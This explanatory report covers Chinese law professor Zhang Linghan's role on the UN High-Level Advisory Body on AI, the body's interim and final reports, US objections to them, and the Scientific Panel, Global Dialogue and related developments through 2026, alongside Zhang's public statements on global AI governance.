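# Zhang Linghan and the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI

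## Zhang Linghan's appointment and how the Advisory Body worked

Zhang Linghan is a Chinese law professor who studies the regulation of algorithms and the internet. She teaches at China University of Political Science and Law and has advised on Chinese technology legislation for years. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed her to the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a 39-member group he asked to advise on how countries should govern AI together. It published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024. In March 2024, Zhang and other academics released a scholars' draft of an AI law for China, a proposal with no legal force. Her name is listed first on the draft.

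Because of that overlap, readers may look for Zhang's views in the UN reports, or for the UN's views in the Chinese draft. How far this is justified depends on how the Advisory Body chose its members and agreed on its texts.

### Zhang's career

Zhang earned all three of her law degrees at Jilin University and was later a visiting scholar at Cornell, according to the staff page of China University of Political Science and Law (2022). One of her books, *Research on Tort Liability of Online Virtual Property*, applies the law of civil wrongs to property that exists only online. Another, *Governing Power: Regulation of Algorithms in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, is closer to the work that made her known and won a Chinese prize for young legal scholars. Her articles cover platforms, personal information and cross-border data. She also works in family law. Her biography in the UN's *Members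 of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists a seat on the council of China's family law society and a translation of a book on American and Asian feminist law.

Zhang's expert posts probably matter more to her standing in Beijing than her books do. She sits on a science and technology committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and on a committee that gives the Ministry of Public Security legal advice on cybersecurity. She also belongs to professional bodies for internet law and information security law, and to a national group on AI ethics. These are advisory seats rather than government jobs. *Zhang Linghan*, a short profile by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes years of advice on legislation about algorithms, platforms, data security and AI, much as her university does. By February 2026 she was also dean of her university's School of Artificial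 Intelligence and Law, according to Li's China Daily article *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (2026).

The American magazine TIME put Zhang on its 2024 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. In *Zhang Linghan* (2024), the TIME editor Charlie Campbell wrote that China was the first country to introduce binding AI rules, starting with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, and credited much of that progress to her influence. He took her two ministry seats as a sign of how highly Beijing values her expertise. He also noted that she had spoken out on regulating military AI and on giving countries of every size a say in global standards.

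The profile gives little support for the big claim about Zhang's influence. Campbell did not name a rule or clause that Zhang shaped, and Zhang's own university claims only that she took part in advisory work. The profile also says that China had circulated the scholars' draft, which makes an academic proposal look like a government bill. It is good evidence of Zhang's reputation but much weaker evidence of her influence. Geopolitechs' *Professor Zhang Linghan*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, likewise calls her a leading scholar in the field with an unusually global outlook, though its author adds that the two are close friends.

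### Why Guterres wanted an advisory body

Guterres first proposed an advisory group on AI in 2020, in a plan for digital cooperation, but nobody acted on the idea until 2023, after chatbots had taken off. On 18 July 2023 the Security Council held its first debate on AI. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity to help govern the technology. His models included the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science. He announced the advisory group in the same speech, as "a first step".

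So Guterres had a possible agency in mind from the start. That September, TIME's *How the U.N. Plans to Shape the Future of AI* reported that he and his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, supported the idea. The Advisory Body's final report stopped short of recommending an agency.

Guterres gave his wider reasons at the launch on 26 October 2023 (UN, 2023). He argued that AI expertise was concentrated in a handful of companies and countries, and that this could deepen inequality between nations. He worried about disinformation, surveillance and fraud, but insisted that developing countries stood to gain a great deal if they had access to the technology. He wanted preliminary recommendations within about two months on international governance, a shared understanding of the risks, and using AI to speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

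The schedule was tight because Guterres wanted the advice to feed into the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders planned for September 2024, and into negotiations over the Global Digital Compact. UN News' *New UN Advisory Body aims to harness AI for the common good* said the summit was meant to reaffirm the commitment to sustainable development, and the Compact to ensure that everyone benefits from new technology. The Compact was also Guterres's idea. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing by an organisation that follows the Council's work, traces it to his earlier report *Our Common Agenda*.

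Leaders adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader text, the Pact for the Future. It is a set of political commitments, not a treaty. A later negotiating text from the UN (2025) describes the Compact's scope as "the non-military domain", so it leaves out the military uses of AI that Zhang had wanted countries to regulate. On AI, governments promised to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel (the Scientific Panel) to assess evidence about AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others would discuss policy.

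The Advisory Body had published its final report only three days earlier, on 19 September. The report could still have had an effect, because the body's members had briefed governments several times that spring. The Compact refers to their recommendation for a global AI fund, so the negotiators evidently knew what the report would contain. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) loosely describes the connection as "inspiration" for the member states.

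### How the UN chose the members

Anyone could nominate candidates, including governments. The UN announced the public call in an email of 9 August 2023, archived on a mailing list run by Internet Rights and Principles (2023), and closed it on 31 August. In the call, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the UN allowed people to nominate themselves and asked for expertise in AI governance or in a field that uses AI. The organisers also wanted a balance of regions, genders, ages and disciplines.

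Guterres formally chose the members, but in practice Gill's office selected them, with input from other UN organisations such as UNESCO. *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* (Henshall, 2023), published in TIME, attributes this account of the selection to a senior UN official who briefed reporters. When reporters asked about conflicts of interest, a fair question for a group that included technology executives, the official said impartiality would "come about organically" once people with different interests sat at the same table. The member list and biographies don't show whether the Chinese government nominated Zhang or she came in through the public call.

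The sources differ on how many people the UN had to choose from. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a set of slides by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, reports more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries in response to the August call, while a UN overview page gives "over 2,000 nominations". Neither source explains the difference. Some people may have received more than one nomination, or the larger figure may include names that governments sent separately, but these are guesses.

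Sources disagree on the number of members. An early plan, the UN's *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, called for at most 32 experts. The final terms of reference provided for 38 members "as well as a member Secretary", which makes 39. The secretary was almost certainly Gill, because his office housed the group's staff and his is the only name without a country on the official list, the UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023). News reports that counted 38, such as GZERO Media's *The UN takes on AI* (2023), probably left him out.

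The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, was a member, as were executives from Microsoft and Sony. Other members included the United Arab Emirates' AI minister, Singapore's chief AI officer, academics, digital rights campaigners and a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics. Besides Zhang, the lawyers included Nighat Dad, who runs a digital rights group in Pakistan, and Jimena Viveros, an adviser at Mexico's Supreme Court.

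Two members, Zhang and Zeng Yi, were listed under China, the same number as for India and Japan and one fewer than for the United States. Zeng runs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and already had a long record in international AI ethics, including on expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization. The UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), the record of the July debate, shows him as an invited speaker alongside Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Zhang's UN biography mentions no earlier international panel. She brought a close knowledge of Chinese regulation, which Zeng, a scientist, had approached mainly through ethics.

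Governments kept more control over the later Scientific Panel. Guterres recommended 40 of more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, according to a UN Q&A page. The two Chinese candidates on that list were Song Haitao and Wang Jian, so neither Zhang nor Zeng moved to the new panel.

### What the Advisory Body could do

The terms of reference, reprinted in an annex to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), required the members to submit two reports to Guterres and the member states. The first, due by the end of 2023, was a high-level analysis of options for governing AI internationally. The second, due by 31 August 2024 after feedback on the first, "may provide detailed recommendations" on what a new international AI agency would do, what form it would take and when it might start. This wording allowed the members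 to advise against an agency or say little about it.

The members could not adopt rules, inspect companies or commit a government to anything, and Henshall wrote on the first day that the group would have "little power itself". Under the group's terms, members also had to avoid duplicating existing work and respect the prerogatives of the UN's own agencies, governments and industry. Voluntary donations from outside the regular UN budget paid for the work. The group ran for twelve months, though Guterres could have extended it.

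| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | Guterres announces the members |
| 27 October 2023 | First meeting, online |
| 7–8 December 2023 | Meeting in New York |
| 21 December 2023 | Interim report |
| 11–13 March 2024 | Meeting in Geneva |
| 28–29 May 2024 | Meeting in Singapore |
| 19 September 2024 | Final report |
| 22 September 2024 | World leaders adopt the Global Digital Compact |

The three meetings in person add up to seven days. Much of the rest happened in more than 40 working group meetings. The UN AI Advisory Body's *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) names five groups:

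- Opportunities and Enablers
- Risks and Challenges
- Interoperability, meaning how well different countries' rules fit together
- Alignment with Norms and Values
- International Institutions

Ten further themes, among them gender, open-source software and the future of work, cut across all five working groups. The interim report does not show who sat in which group. Zhang's background would have suited her to the one on interoperability or the one on norms, but this is speculation. The missing names are a loss because a member's influence on the text would most likely show in the working groups.

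In its feedback on the interim report, the US government asked for greater transparency and for several chances to review the analysis behind the recommendations.

The members consulted widely. The UN's *Governing AI for Humanity press release* reports more than 2,000 participants, over 250 written submissions and 18 sessions on particular subjects. The list of consultations in the final report includes a visit to China by Gill's office from 9 to 12 April 2024 and a UN University conference in Macau later that month. The list gives no names, so it doesn't show whether Zhang was involved in either.

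### Personal capacity and majority consensus

Members of the Advisory Body served in their personal capacity, not as representatives of their employers, and its reports did not bind those employers. This applied to Zhang as it did to Murati or Manyika, so what she said there cannot be taken as the position of the Chinese government or her university.

The personal-capacity rule determines whom a member formally speaks for, but not how freely that person thinks or what they hear from colleagues back home. Several members were serving ministers or officials, and they probably did not set aside their governments' views. Zhang held no government office that the UN mentions, but she advised two Chinese ministries. Neither her advisory work nor the personal-capacity rule is enough to establish how close she was to Beijing's position on any given question.

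Each report opens or closes with a statement of the second rule, that the text represents "a majority consensus" and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement; by "unilateral" they presumably meant "unanimous". The statement names no dissenters. The terms of reference contain no voting procedure, so it is not clear how large a majority a disputed passage needed.

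Zhang's name on the member list shows that she broadly agreed with the findings, but not that she wrote, proposed or even liked any particular recommendation. If the final report and the scholars' draft share an idea, she may have carried it from one to the other, or both groups may have picked it up from a debate that was widespread in 2024. Deciding between these explanations takes evidence from outside the reports, such as Zhang's own account of what she argued for.

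## The interim and final reports, and what is known of Zhang's part

### The interim report

The members identified a "global governance deficit" in their interim report of December 2023. They wrote that a few companies in even fewer countries controlled most of the data, computing power and talent behind AI, and received most of the rewards. National rules applied only within each country, although AI systems operated across borders. The members acknowledged that many guidelines already existed, and that many of them used the same words, such as fairness and transparency. But countries had not agreed on how to put those words into practice, and in many places AI companies were in effect regulating themselves.

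The members also worried that some people would go without AI. They wrote of an "AI divide" between countries that can build and use the technology and countries that cannot, and noted that more than 2.6 billion people still had no internet access. They thought too much caution was harmful too. For example, strict limits on AI in schools might protect children's privacy, but they might also keep AI's help from the hundreds of millions of students who have no good school.

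The interim report proposed five principles for any new global institution. Everyone should benefit from AI, and every country should have a part in governing it. AI should serve the public interest. AI governance should develop alongside rules on data, including shared pools of public data. It should be universal and work through a network of institutions, with companies, academics and civil society taking part. It should be based on the UN Charter, human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals.

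Few governments would publicly object to any of that, but the explanations of the principles go further. The members wrote that self-regulation was not enough and that governments had to enforce binding norms. They also wanted "a new organizational structure" for coordination and supervision. The headline of the launch press release from the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) referred to "a potential institution on AI governance".

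Yet the members proposed no particular institution. They wanted to settle what international governance had to do before choosing its form. They listed seven functions, running roughly from advice to enforcement:

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading, through an expert process similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.
2. Make different countries' rules compatible, under a Global AI Governance Framework that UN members would endorse.
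3. Harmonise technical standards and methods of managing risk.
4. Help people develop and use AI across borders, with arrangements for testing, liability and disputes.
5. Share talent, computing power, data and open-source models, especially with poorer countries.
6. Monitor risks, collect reports of incidents and coordinate emergency responses.
7. Hold governments and companies to agreed norms, some of which might have to be legally binding.

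A table at the end of the interim report divides this work into 15 smaller tasks and estimates how long each would take to set up. Regrouped by time, it looks like this:

| Estimated time | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 6–12 months | Scientific assessment; horizon scanning; risk classification; inclusive participation; regular meetings and shared learning; coordination between international bodies |
| 12–24 months | Access to benefits; capacity building; joint research; aligning policies and norms; standard setting |
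| 24–36 months | Negotiating new norms, including treaties |
| 36 months | Enforcement; emergency response; monitoring and verification |

The timeline starts with tasks that need only experts and meetings and ends with those that require governments to give up some control. Some of the later tasks are ambitious, such as emergency response, which includes "off-switches" that countries would maintain together. The members did not explain their estimates, and three years for enforcement looks optimistic, since their own final report traces the control of chemical weapons from the Hague Convention of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

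### The American objections

The Advisory Body invited comments until the end of March 2024. The US government's reply was polite about the interim report but opposed most of what might follow from it. On 21 March, the General Assembly had adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, sponsored by the United States and more than 120 other countries. The US government did not want anyone to read that resolution as a call for new UN agencies. It argued that proposing any new panel, fund, partnership or process was "premature" until someone had shown what existing institutions could not do.

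Their main reason was that AI is a general-purpose technology whose risks depend on how people use it. They suggested that the UN's food agency could look at AI in farming and its weather agency at AI in forecasting. Private standards bodies could keep writing standards, and the Internet Governance Forum, an existing UN meeting, could host talks on making national rules compatible. Several UN agencies were already helping poorer countries build AI skills.

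They argued against a scientific panel for AI by comparing it with the climate panel, which they said had succeeded because climate scientists already agreed on a good deal. AI researchers, they wrote, disagree even about what counts as evidence for a claim about future systems, so a panel would report the intuitions of whichever experts the UN chose and present them as the view of the field.

This objection is serious for a panel that has to deliver a single verdict, but weaker for one that can also describe disagreement. The mandate in the final report covers both areas of consensus and areas that need more research. The argument about existing agencies also has a gap, because a food agency can study AI in farming, but no agency would be responsible for general-purpose models.

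Other respondents took the opposite view, and some wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". Every group gave its strongest support to the principle on international law and human rights. The members responded in the final report by putting human rights "at the centre" of AI governance. The feedback also convinced them that they had said too little about data.

### What the final report found

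In September 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI divided the governance deficit into gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. The evidence on representation is the most striking. The members took seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted which countries had endorsed each:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
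- a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit, in Britain (2023)
- the ministerial statement from the next summit, in Seoul (2024)

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none from its Western European and Others group.

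China, a leading AI power, had joined only two of the seven initiatives. It had accepted the G20 principles as a G20 member, and it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but six months later it did not endorse the Seoul statement. The remaining initiatives come from groups China does not belong to.

Counting signatures is a crude way to measure influence. The count also leaves out the UN's own work, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Because it excludes the most universal forum, it will tend to show a need for one. Still, it is hard to dispute that most countries had no part in the agreements that were shaping the debate.

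Coordination was poor inside the UN too. The members found 29 documents on AI from the UN and related organisations, none of them binding. On implementation, they found no global fund large enough to help poorer countries acquire AI skills and equipment. They estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023.

### The seven recommendations

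The members wanted an independent scientific panel of 30 to 50 experts. It would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new dangers appeared. It would mostly collect and assess other people's research. Its findings would inform a policy dialogue, in which governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year alongside existing UN events. At these meetings, countries could compare their rules and voluntarily report AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own authorities.

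The main international standards bodies had adopted 117 AI standards by June 2024, up from three in 2018, yet terms such as "fairness" and "safety" still had no agreed definition. To address this, the proposed standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and look for gaps, but the UN would not write standards itself.

Three recommendations concern the AI divide. A capacity development network would link training centres around the world to give officials, researchers and entrepreneurs teaching, computing time and data. A global fund would help support this with money and donated resources. The members wanted the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide" but did not promise anyone the computing power that even rich countries struggle to obtain. A global data framework would set common principles for the data that developers use to train AI, with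 model contracts and trusts through which people could pool their data without losing their rights to it.

The last recommendation was to create a small, civilian-focused AI office within the UN Secretariat to support the other measures and advise the Secretary-General. The members had strong views on military AI and urged governments to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but they included none of this in the seven recommendations.

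Set against the interim report's functions, the recommendations keep most of the advice and assistance and little of the enforcement.

| Interim function | Closest proposal in the final report | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Scientific panel | Kept, but without risk ratings for individual models |
| Compatible rules | Policy dialogue | Weaker: regular talks replace a framework endorsed by the UN |
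| Standards and risk management | Standards exchange | Weaker: the UN only provides a forum |
| Cross-border development and use | Data framework and shared testing facilities | Partly kept; nothing on liability |
| Talent, computing power and data | Capacity network, fund and data framework | Kept, in more detail |
| Monitoring and emergency response | Voluntary incident reports; extra panel reports | Much weaker; no emergency response |
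| Compliance | None | Left for a possible future agency |

### Why there was no agency

The members discussed at length the agency mentioned in their terms of reference, and decided against it for the time being. After consultations, they concluded that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Governments were also reluctant to create an expensive new organisation, and such powers would first require a treaty. The members concentrated on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

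They also doubted the usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors deal with specific materials that are hard to hide and mostly held by governments. AI is much harder to define, private companies build the most powerful systems, and a weapon that uses AI may be inexpensive and hard to spot.

Expert opinion in 2024 probably made restraint easier. In May the UN surveyed 348 AI specialists from 68 countries. Of these, 78 per cent were concerned or very concerned about damage to the reliability of information, and 75 per cent about governments using AI in war. Fewer than half felt the same about AI systems acting in ways nobody intended, the danger that would most obviously call for an international inspectorate.

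The members named three things that might change their minds: the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain, systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". They admitted that if they waited for such signs, a response might come too late because AI moves so quickly, so they wanted the scientific panel to keep watch. That is sensible, but a panel can only warn governments, which would then have to start negotiating an agency from nothing.

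### What governments did next

Despite the American objections, world leaders promised both the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, about six months after the US sent its comments. Instead of creating the fund, they asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity building. The AI office came into being only in a looser form, when the technology envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in 2025, with a remit much wider than AI.

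The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, which set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Dialogue meets once a year, though the Advisory Body had wanted it to meet twice. The American University of Paris' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, as the Dialogue's leaders.

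The Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel in February 2026, and Zhang was not among its members. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that the members would work independently of governments and companies, and that their fields ranged from machine learning to public health and human rights. The panel published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, and China Daily (2026) described it as a shared evidence base for governments. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), all 40 members, who came from all five of the UN's regional groups, co-wrote the preliminary report.

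A diverse panel can therefore agree on a text in under five months, which answers part of the American objection. It is still unclear whether the text reflects the views of AI researchers in general or only those of the 40 people the UN picked. The interim report's timetable allowed 6 to 12 months for setting up scientific assessment, but the first assessment report took two and a half years to arrive.

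The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to the Xinhua report *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke on "Bridging AI Divides" and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to People's Daily's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). His position was nearly the opposite of the American one in 2024. In ICNL's *Five Questions on the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the lawyer Zach Lampell called the Dialogue the first global process of its kind under UN leadership and argued that civil society had an essential role in it.

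Work on capacity building has received less publicity. In *AI capacity building should put people and dignity first*, Gill (2026) asked people not to judge the UN's new network by comparing its funding with global investment in AI, which suggests that the network's budget is small. He saw the network as proof that countries could learn from one another without waiting for outside help.

The harder functions are still missing. On 24 November 2026 Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use the Panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI, ways to verify risks, and a framework with independent oversight. He also repeated his call to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. The Advisory Body had hoped for a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The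 36 months in the interim report's table, counted from the report's publication, would also end in December 2026, and governments have not begun to build the enforcement it describes.

### What is known of Zhang's part

Neither report attributes a passage or a drafting role to Zhang. The final report's member list identifies two co-chairs and names Ian Bremmer and Marietje Schaake as co-rapporteurs, a role that usually involves guiding the writing. Zhang is listed as an ordinary member.

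The interim report compares nine existing efforts to govern AI, including China's interim measures for AI services, the kind of regulation Zhang studies. She could have explained those rules to her colleagues, but their inclusion doesn't show that she did. The list also includes the EU's AI Act and the US president's executive order on AI, and any competent survey in late 2023 would have covered all three.

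Zhang gave an interview as a member to the Chinese newspaper Global Times, published as *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* on 9 November 2023. That was a month before the members first met in person and six weeks before they published anything, so the interview is better evidence of the views she brought to the work than of what she did as a member.

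## Zhang's public statements on global AI governance, 2023 to 2026

Zhang gave her two fullest interviews on global AI governance to the English and Chinese editions of the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. The reporters paraphrased much of what she said. Accounts of her talks are shorter, usually a few sentences in a conference summary.

### November 2023: starting from agreement

The first interview appeared a week after the Bletchley Park summit. Zhang called the summit's Bletchley Declaration "an important step" and, according to the Global Times, thought it proposed international mechanisms for safety research, supervision and education. This overstated the declaration, because the signatories promised to support a research network and to keep meeting but did not plan an international supervisor.

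She mainly argued that AI's risks could spread across borders whether or not governments cooperated. She did not expect a full global agreement, because people still understood the technology poorly and countries were at very different stages in developing and regulating it. She therefore wanted China, the United States and Europe to begin with whatever they already agreed on.

Her example was an executive order on AI that the White House had just issued. She said that, like China's rules, it dealt with watermarks on AI-generated content and with assessments that companies carry out in advance. The aims did overlap, but China's rules bound companies, while the American order mostly told government agencies to write guidance on watermarks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By contrast, since September 2025 China's rules have required AI-generated text, images, audio and video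 to carry a visible notice and a machine-readable label, as Fu (2026) describes in *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* Building on rules that happen to match has a weakness, because one government can remove much of the overlap on its own, as the United States did.

Zhang also criticised American limits on chip exports to China. She accepted that they might slow Chinese research for a while, since the United States dominated the design, manufacture and sale of advanced graphics chips. But she predicted that in the long run they would only make China develop its own technology faster. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 partly supports her view, because it showed that Chinese developers could still build strong models. However, DeepSeek had trained its models on American-designed chips, so its success did not show that China could do without such chips.

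Zhang also made the less familiar argument that a model's risks depend on the language its users speak. She said China had learned this by building Chinese models. A Chinese chatbot has to deal with ambiguity, sarcasm and slang that may carry an insult. She believed that ChatGPT and Claude worked in English and translated for everyone else, so the risk of error grew the more a language differed from English. Chatbots don't run a separate translation step, but developers have trained many of them mostly on English text, so her worry is reasonable. It also matters for international rules, because a model that passes a safety test in English may fail in Chinese or Swahili, and then countries cannot simply accept one another's test results.

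The newspaper asked Zhang about a claim that people in China voice fewer concerns about advanced AI than people in the West. She replied that China was still a follower in the industry, which made the Western concern easier to understand. She presumably meant that those in the lead encounter new dangers first. She insisted that Chinese law had always taken security seriously, and cited rules on data, recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. But those rules deal mainly with harmful content, data and social order, and much less with the loss of control that worried many people at Bletchley.

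Zhang was cautious about international institutions. Some Chinese and Western scientists had called for an international regulator to register and audit advanced AI systems. Zhang agreed that the world lacked common rules and an organisation to coordinate them, but thought it "still too early" to say what kind of body governments could build. She was sure only that UN mechanisms were the most likely to win consensus. She expected news of a future institution at the 2024 Summit of the Future, but before the summit the Advisory Body decided against recommending an agency.

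The newspaper reported that Zhang felt "incredibly honored to represent China" on the Advisory Body, although members formally served in their personal capacity and did not represent their countries. The phrase is the newspaper's paraphrase, and people often use "represent" loosely for anyone who comes from a country. But in the same interview she explained Chinese policy, including the Global AI Governance Initiative that China had launched that October, and said that China supported working on AI governance within the UN. Her government therefore shared her preference for the UN, and the interview doesn't distinguish her own view from the government's.

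### 2024: the UN's place and China's approach

In 2023 Zhang had predicted where countries would most easily agree. In June 2024 she told a seminar that the UN "should be the most important international organization" in global AI governance, according to a TIME profile. The magazine did not give her reasons. She also called for countries of every size to have a say in global standards, so one reason may be that small countries have a vote in the General Assembly but no seat at the G7. That call and her support for regulating military AI are known only from a one-sentence summary in the same profile, so it is unclear whether she wanted a military AI treaty, a ban on some weapons or something milder.

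She appeared twice at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. On 4 July she chaired a panel on international governance at a forum run by Tsinghua University. I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) summarises the speakers' views but not hers. One speaker, Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Canadian think tank CIGI, wanted the UN to introduce globally binding agreements, but chairing the panel does not show that Zhang agreed. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that Chinese scholars played a larger part in AI governance than American ones, who had few ways to take part in policymaking. If he is right, a talk by a well-connected Chinese law professor deserves more attention than a similar talk by an American one.

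The next day Zhang spoke at a forum held by the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI (2024). She criticised risk-based governance, the approach of the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to how dangerous they are. She said China was following a values-based strategy, which meant separating AI's immediate risks from its uncertain future effects, and planning for both short-term and long-term needs, from safe development to services and infrastructure.

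The difference is hard to see in this brief form, because deciding which dangers are immediate is itself a judgement about risk. It may lie in the infrastructure, which is about building AI rather than restraining it. Zhang's other remarks also suggest this emphasis on building AI. She called China a "leading follower" whose rules had to help the technology grow while making clear who was legally responsible for harm. She wanted the country's future AI law to be a "calling card" for its model abroad. She also invoked a "community of shared future for humankind", a standard phrase of Chinese foreign policy.

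Zeng Yi, the other Chinese member of the Advisory Body, was more specific at the same forum, calling for the UN to set up a central AI office like the EU's. Two months later the Advisory Body recommended an AI office, though a small one without the European office's powers. Zeng, unlike Zhang, is therefore on record as arguing for something close to a final recommendation before it came out.

### February 2025: after the Paris summit

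Zhang's second long interview followed the AI Action Summit in Paris, which drew 1,500 people from more than 100 countries. Liu (2025) published Zhang's account of the summit in *巴黎AI峰会与会中国专家接受《环球时报》专访*. Zhang thought the mood had changed since the earlier summits in Britain and South Korea. Governments still talked about safety, but she sensed that they were anxious to develop their own AI. Discussions rarely reached a conclusion because there was so much uncertainty about world politics, American policy and the direction of the technology.

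She blamed the United States for part of this. She said that American talk of keeping "dominance" had annoyed many countries, and that the United States had abandoned its role on safety while Britain was not strong enough to take over. Both countries declined to sign the summit's declaration. Zhang concluded that nobody was leading international AI governance and asked who would fill the gap. In the published interview she did not answer the question or propose the UN, which is surprising for a former member of the Advisory Body.

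She also criticised France, arguing that even skilful diplomacy could not make up for a lack of technical strength. France had planned to release a large model but failed to produce one, she said, and was now promising to invest €109 billion. The French company Mistral had been releasing large models since 2023, so she may have meant a government-backed one. American and European experts she spoke to were waiting to see whether France would follow through.

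Much of the interview was about DeepSeek, whose freely downloadable model had just made headlines around the world. Zhang said that although DeepSeek was not on the official agenda for the first day's main events, experts from the United States, India, the Middle East and Africa wanted to talk to her about it. Some American friends told her they had had a "DeepSeek week". She recalled that foreigners at earlier meetings had mostly worried that people would misuse Chinese AI, and said they now saw China as a respected competitor on a level with the United States. She added that DeepSeek's openness gave it a moral advantage over Western companies that were open only in name. Her account rests on private conversations with people she did not name, retold to a Chinese newspaper, so it is better evidence of how she saw China's new standing than of what foreign experts thought.

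After hearing the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li speak about human-centred AI, Zhang said that the "people-centred" principle abroad differed in essence from the Chinese idea. Years of discussion had brought the wording closer together, she said, but the meanings needed more study. In 2023 she had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion, saying that China's initiative and the Bletchley Declaration both took a human-centric approach and that this reflected the common needs of the international community.

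In 2025, she did not explain the difference. She may have meant that Western documents usually start from the rights of individuals, while Chinese ones give more weight to the welfare of the people collectively. Whatever she meant, the remark complicates her advice to begin where countries already agree, because they may agree on a phrase but not on its meaning. The Advisory Body had described the same problem with words such as "fairness" in its interim report.

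### February 2026: the Scientific Panel

Zhang's latest known statement on global governance dates from 6 February 2026, six days before the General Assembly was due to vote on the members of the Scientific Panel. She told Li that each country's AI policy depends on its economy, politics and level of technology, and that the panel would give policymakers everywhere an objective, scientifically rigorous assessment of the state of AI. She was turning back to the UN after leaving the question open in the Paris interview, and her statement fits her earlier view that gaps in understanding hold back agreement.

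Zhang also said that in a global AI crisis, the panel would quickly identify the key people and organisations and set off a coordinated response. That goes well beyond the panel's mandate, and the Advisory Body had left emergency response out of its final recommendations. She may have been describing her hopes for the panel, or the newspaper may have shortened a more careful answer.

From 2023 to 2026, Zhang maintained that AI's risks cross borders and that governments have to deal with them together. Her view of China changed the most, from a follower to a "leading follower" and then to a country that others regarded as a rival to the United States. This change matters for her views on institutions because a follower has good reason to seek a place in bodies that others lead, while a rival can found its own, as China did in 2026.

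### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, ten days after the UN's Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The organisation covers innovation, development and governance, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. Its founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that the organisation is independent of the UN, though Guterres attended the signing.

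Whether this conflicts with putting the UN first depends on what the organisation does. Much of what China announced in Shanghai that week was practical help, including 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union. Such help could support the UN's efforts to narrow the AI divide. In CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), the Kenyan academic Joseph Muliaro Wafula suggested an existing UN-supported training network could speed up the work. Golestan Sally Radwan of the UN Environment Programme hoped the organisation would invite her agency to take part.

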